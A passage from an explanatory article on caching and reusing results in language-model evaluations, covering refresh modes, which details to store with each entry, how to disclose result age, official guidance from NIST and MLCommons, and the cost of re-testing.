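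A refresh mode ignores stored answers, makes new calls and saves the results. AI GO! calls this `update`, and Mitra calls it "write-only". It suits an evaluation before a release. But if the store keeps only one answer per key, a refresh overwrites the old answers that a spot check or a comparison of judges would need. Mitra's framework uses a database that keeps earlier versions of its tables, so the user can still look up what the cache contained on a past date.

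*ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes a pipeline of language-model calls whose developers tested it both with and without stored results. With the cache on, repeating an unchanged stage gave identical output, which showed that they could reproduce a result. They then emptied the cache and ran the pipeline several more times to see how much its results varied. An audit of the cache identified the risk of moving aliases. It also found that the pipeline re-read some of its records from an outside folder and could fail silently if that folder was missing.

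### What to store with each entry

The ForkSCOPE audit is a good argument for keeping an entry's details with the entry itself. These are the most useful ones:

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Raw answer, including any refusal message or error | Judging the answer again later |
| Exact request, after the software has added its own text and settings | Repeating the call |
| Model name requested and model name returned | Spotting redirected names and fallback models |
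| Provider and address | Separating services that offer the same model |
| Date and time of the original call | Finding entries affected by an incident |
| Versions of the evaluation software and prompt set | Finding entries affected by a bug or correction |
| Judge's model, settings, rubric and full reply | Parsing the reply again, or explaining a changed verdict |

An evaluator should also record how long each call took, as Mitra's cache does. A reply that arrives far faster than usual may have come from a cache at a gateway or provider.

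Recording a detail doesn't prevent an outdated result from being reused unless the software also checks that detail. Akre and colleagues' tool records the configuration of the serving software but doesn't compare it when looking for a stored match. Users have to give the test a new name when they change that configuration, and someone who forgets will get the old result.

### What to disclose

A report that reuses results should give their share and age separately for generations and verdicts. For example, it might read, "Of 5,000 generations, 4,100 come from calls on 2 November and 900 from calls on 30 November. One judge version scored all of them on 1 December." Giving only the generations' average age of 24 days would hide that most of them are a month old.

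The report should also include each group's failure rate. If the rate is 8% for the older answers and 14% for the newer ones, the combined 9.1% may not describe either the old model or the new one. The difference could also come from the prompts, if the evaluator called the model only for prompts that had changed.

Finally, the report should describe any spot check, including its size and the ordinary variation it was compared with. Akre and colleagues set a good example by warning that each of their figures comes from a single measurement, so readers should treat small differences as indicative only.

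### Official guidance

The most specific official advice on records comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It recommends keeping full logs of both the target model and the judge, and recording the model version, provider, exact code version and all relevant settings. It also recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run, which makes a development answer less likely to end up in a release report.

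The network also warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded form, such as at lower precision or with a faulty prompt template. It recommends comparing a small early run with published scores and investigating large differences. When evaluators find a problem, they should decide whether to re-run the affected parts. This advice supports invalidating stored results in response to events and tests. The section on tracking results sets no expiry period.

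But the guidance is mainly about measuring capabilities. It excludes tests of safeguards, including refusal tests, and tests of how a model tends to behave. Its advice on logs applies equally to the bank-email example. It also suggests comparing results with published scores, but that is less useful there because safety scores depend so heavily on the judge.

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced a draft of voluntary practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for NIST. It concluded that testing has to continue after a system is released, but listed the best interval between tests as an open question. No official standard has settled that interval, so an evaluator who chooses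 a week or a month is making their own judgement.

MLCommons, an industry group that runs the safety benchmark AILuminate, has a stricter rule for what counts as the same system. According to its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, any change that affects how a system works from end to end, including a new temperature or system prompt, makes it a different system for the benchmark. An outside evaluator can apply this rule to a hosted model only if the provider discloses its changes.

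MLCommons requires anyone who cites an official AILuminate grade to give the language, the benchmark version, the system and the date they retrieved the result. The retrieval date is useful if the published grade later changes, but it doesn't show when the test took place.

Prompts also need to be updated. AILuminate has 24,000 human-written prompts, kept private, with reserve sets to rotate in. MLCommons (2026) still expects the benchmark to become less useful over time and is building a system to keep its prompts fresh. When a prompt is replaced, the stored answers to the old prompt can't be reused for the new one.

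### The cost of a wrong decision

How much to re-test depends on what happens if the stored result is wrong. Suppose releasing an unsafe product would cost a company $10 million, there is an 11% chance that the model has changed since last week, and one in 50 such changes would reverse the release decision. Relying on the week-old result then has an expected cost of 0.11 × 0.02 × $10 million, or $22,000.

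If a new run costs $161, the company should pay for it. If the target model is an agent and the run costs a hundred times as much ($16,100), a full re-run is still worth the money, but a spot check may be better value. Checking 200 of the 5,000 answers would cost about $640. Some checks would trigger a full run, which brings the average cost to about $3,000. If the check catches 80% of the changes that matter, it avoids $17,600 of the expected loss.

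These figures are invented, and they leave out harm to people outside the company, which is a reason to test more than the calculation suggests. The calculation also depends on the evaluator having chosen a sensible threshold for the check. Chishti and colleagues propose setting a separate threshold for each kind of risk and blocking a release if it fails any of them. In their example for a coding assistant, database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, and there must be no security violations. They say they chose such thresholds by intuition, and that strict limits can cause many false alarms when a model's answers vary.

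Reusing stored results makes more sense during development. A developer who picks the second-best rubric because of an outdated answer loses an afternoon, and may still catch the mistake in the final evaluation. Reuse lets the developer try more rubrics, repeat a failure exactly while looking for its cause, and test the scoring code without waiting for the model. AI GO! reuses results by default, which suits this work. The developer has to change that setting to `update` or `no-cache` before the final evaluation, or the release decision may be based on the answers used for debugging.
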